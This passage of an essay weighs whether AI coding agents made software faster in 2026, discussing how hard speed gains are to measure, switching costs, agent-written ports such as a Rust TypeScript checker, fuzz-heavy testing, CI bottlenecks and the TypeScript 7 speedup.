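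The trial also suggests why companies undervalue speed even when they try to measure it. Luu gives no margin of error, and a difference of 0.5% is very hard to detect. Suppose that 5% of visitors sign up, and a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a relative rise of 0.5% in signups at the usual 5% significance level. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of visitors it needs for each version of the page is about

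16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is 0.05, the signup rate, and d is 0.00025, the difference to detect. That comes to about 12 million visitors per version. A company with 100,000 visitors a month would have to run the trial for twenty years. Revenue is usually noisier than signups, so a trial of revenue would need even more. The speedup could pay for itself many times over and the company would never see it in the data.

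Speed has larger effects when customers can easily switch. Wayne recalls in Computer Things that the code editor VS Code beat Atom partly by starting much faster, and that Firefox advertised its speed in 2017 to win back users. He also mentions the popular claim that every 100 milliseconds of loading time cost Amazon some percentage of its revenue, but he doesn't know how true it is and notes that Amazon has become slow again. These are anecdotes about products with close substitutes. People can change browsers in a few minutes and still use the same websites.

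Many products have no close substitute. People who find a social network slow can't move to a faster one unless their friends move too, so a slow one only has to be better than having none. A company may also pick a slow web application over a faster installed program because its IT department doesn't have to install it. In cases like these, the supplier loses nothing from the slowness, even if customers dislike it.

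Agents could weaken some of this protection by making rivals cheaper to build. Two people are trying to build a rival to Postgres, called pgrust, which would hardly have been possible a few years ago. Such projects threaten a supplier protected mainly by the amount of code a competitor would have to write, but they do little against one whose users stay because their friends, files or colleagues are already there.

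Gandhi also argues that people tolerate more slowness when an agent does the waiting. A programmer who has handed over a task no longer sits through a slow build or notices lag in the editor. Norman finds this attitude in Hansson's keynote, where the user hands off a task as if to a coworker and comes back when there is something to review.

Several heavy users of agents have reacted the other way. Luu worked on ripgrep because his agents' searches were holding up his machine. *tsrs* (Schwenk, 2026) describes a Rust port of TypeScript, the widely used version of JavaScript with type checking. The port, written entirely by agents, cut the type check at the company Owner from 80 seconds to 7. If an agent runs that check 20 times during a task, the checks take nearly 27 minutes with the old version and just over two with the new one. The delay is less irritating when nobody is watching, but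 it still postpones the result, and agents run such checks more often than people do. In any case, Gandhi's point is about programmers' tools, and customers still have to wait for slow shopping pages themselves.

### Cheaper tests

The best reply to Gandhi's point about costs is that agents also help with the work that comes after the code is written. In July, Luu wrote that he was fairly comfortable shipping large amounts of agent-written code without review, because the highest-quality workflow he had seen or heard of relied on heavy testing and no review. He recommends fuzzing, a form of random testing. One sceptic who read his post had Claude try fuzzing and found several classes of bugs worth fixing. Luu says others who adopted a similar process also found bugs immediately.

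Speedups suit this approach better than new features because a team can check the new version of the program against the old one. With a reliable benchmark, the team can also easily test for regressions in speed. Zig's compiler is an exception, because a bug that depends on the order in which threads run may not appear in a given test run.

More tests also cause delays. Miller (2026) writes in *AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development* that he used AI aggressively to expand the tests for two of his open-source projects, Wolverine and Marten. Each change to Wolverine must now pass 46 automated checks, and each change to Marten 32, partly because the checks repeat the same tests on different versions of the surrounding software. GitHub, which runs the checks, has also started limiting how many machines a project can use at once. Waiting for tests has become the main bottleneck,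 and when the risk seems low, Miller is going back to running them on his own computer.

That fits apenwarr's point about waiting, but it may weaken Luu's argument less than it seems to. Miller's bottleneck is computer time, which usually costs less than a programmer's time, and an agent can speed up a slow test suite because the suite is itself a program. Deciding what the tests should check is harder to speed up.

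By October, Luu was reporting that this last problem had got worse. In July he had tested GPT-5.6 Sol by asking it to implement zstd, a data compression format. GPT-6 Astra then passed all the zstd tests in more than 99% of attempts, at about $1 each, so he needed harder tasks and moved on to an email protocol and to Pandoc, a program that converts documents between many formats. Yet he finds that his work gets further from "it just works" with each better model, because the gap between what a model can implement and what it can verify without a lot of help "has been increasing".

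This supports much of Gandhi's argument, since it makes checking a growing share of the work. But Luu adds that better models lead him to take on more ambitious projects, where they still struggle. When someone keeps asking for the same thing, newer models do better, as the results on zstd show. Most slow software needs the same few fixes year after year, and checking those should take less work as models improve. The gap matters more to people building a new database engine than to those adding an index to an old one.

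Luu's other defence is that the essay is about what people can now do, while Gandhi's reply is mostly about what they will do, so both can be right. Gandhi's argument works better against Hansson's keynote, which came close to a forecast.

### Did software get faster in 2026?

People kept complaining about slow software through the year, as before. In 2023, jmmv.dev's *fast machines slow machines* compared an old computer, on which programs opened instantly, with a new one on which they lagged, and concluded that the latency of modern interfaces was "terrible and getting worse". In November 2026, Norman wrote in Skill Issue's *Software Is (Not) Getting Better* that computers are not much less buggy than they were 20 or 30 years ago, and that language models haven't changed this. He says some organizations now make tens of thousands of code changes a day, but only a few of them are improving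 their users' experience, while most waste the opportunity. This is his opinion from experience, and it is more about quality in general than speed.

Luu guessed in August that serious performance gains were probably happening quietly at many companies. The public examples are mostly single programs. Claude.ai became much faster in August. Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun in June, which made it start 10% faster on Linux, but hardly anyone noticed any other difference, according to Willison.

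TypeScript had a bigger speedup, and people deserve most of the credit. Microsoft announced a much faster version in *A 10x Faster TypeScript* in March 2025, when agents could almost never match an expert's optimization of a mature library. That version became TypeScript 7, written in the language Go. In *I didn't believe the TypeScript*, Desman tried it on an application of more than 260,000 lines, and type checking took 11.6 seconds instead of 77.1, making it 6.6 times as fast. Desman also planted four common errors, and the old and new versions reported them identically. Schwenk's speedup was larger than Desman's, at about 11 times, but they measured different codebases, so the figures don't show which port is faster.

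None of this shows a trend, because people publish the programs they have sped up and seldom announce that one has become slower. To find out whether there is a trend, somebody would have to time the same ordinary programs, including some that nobody had tried to optimize, on the same machines at the beginning and end of the year.

The examples (type checkers, compilers, file search and coding agents) are all tools that programmers use themselves, so the people who suffer the delays can also fix them. But the clerks and receptionists in Wayne's newsletter can't hand their employer's booking system to an agent, however little the repair would cost.
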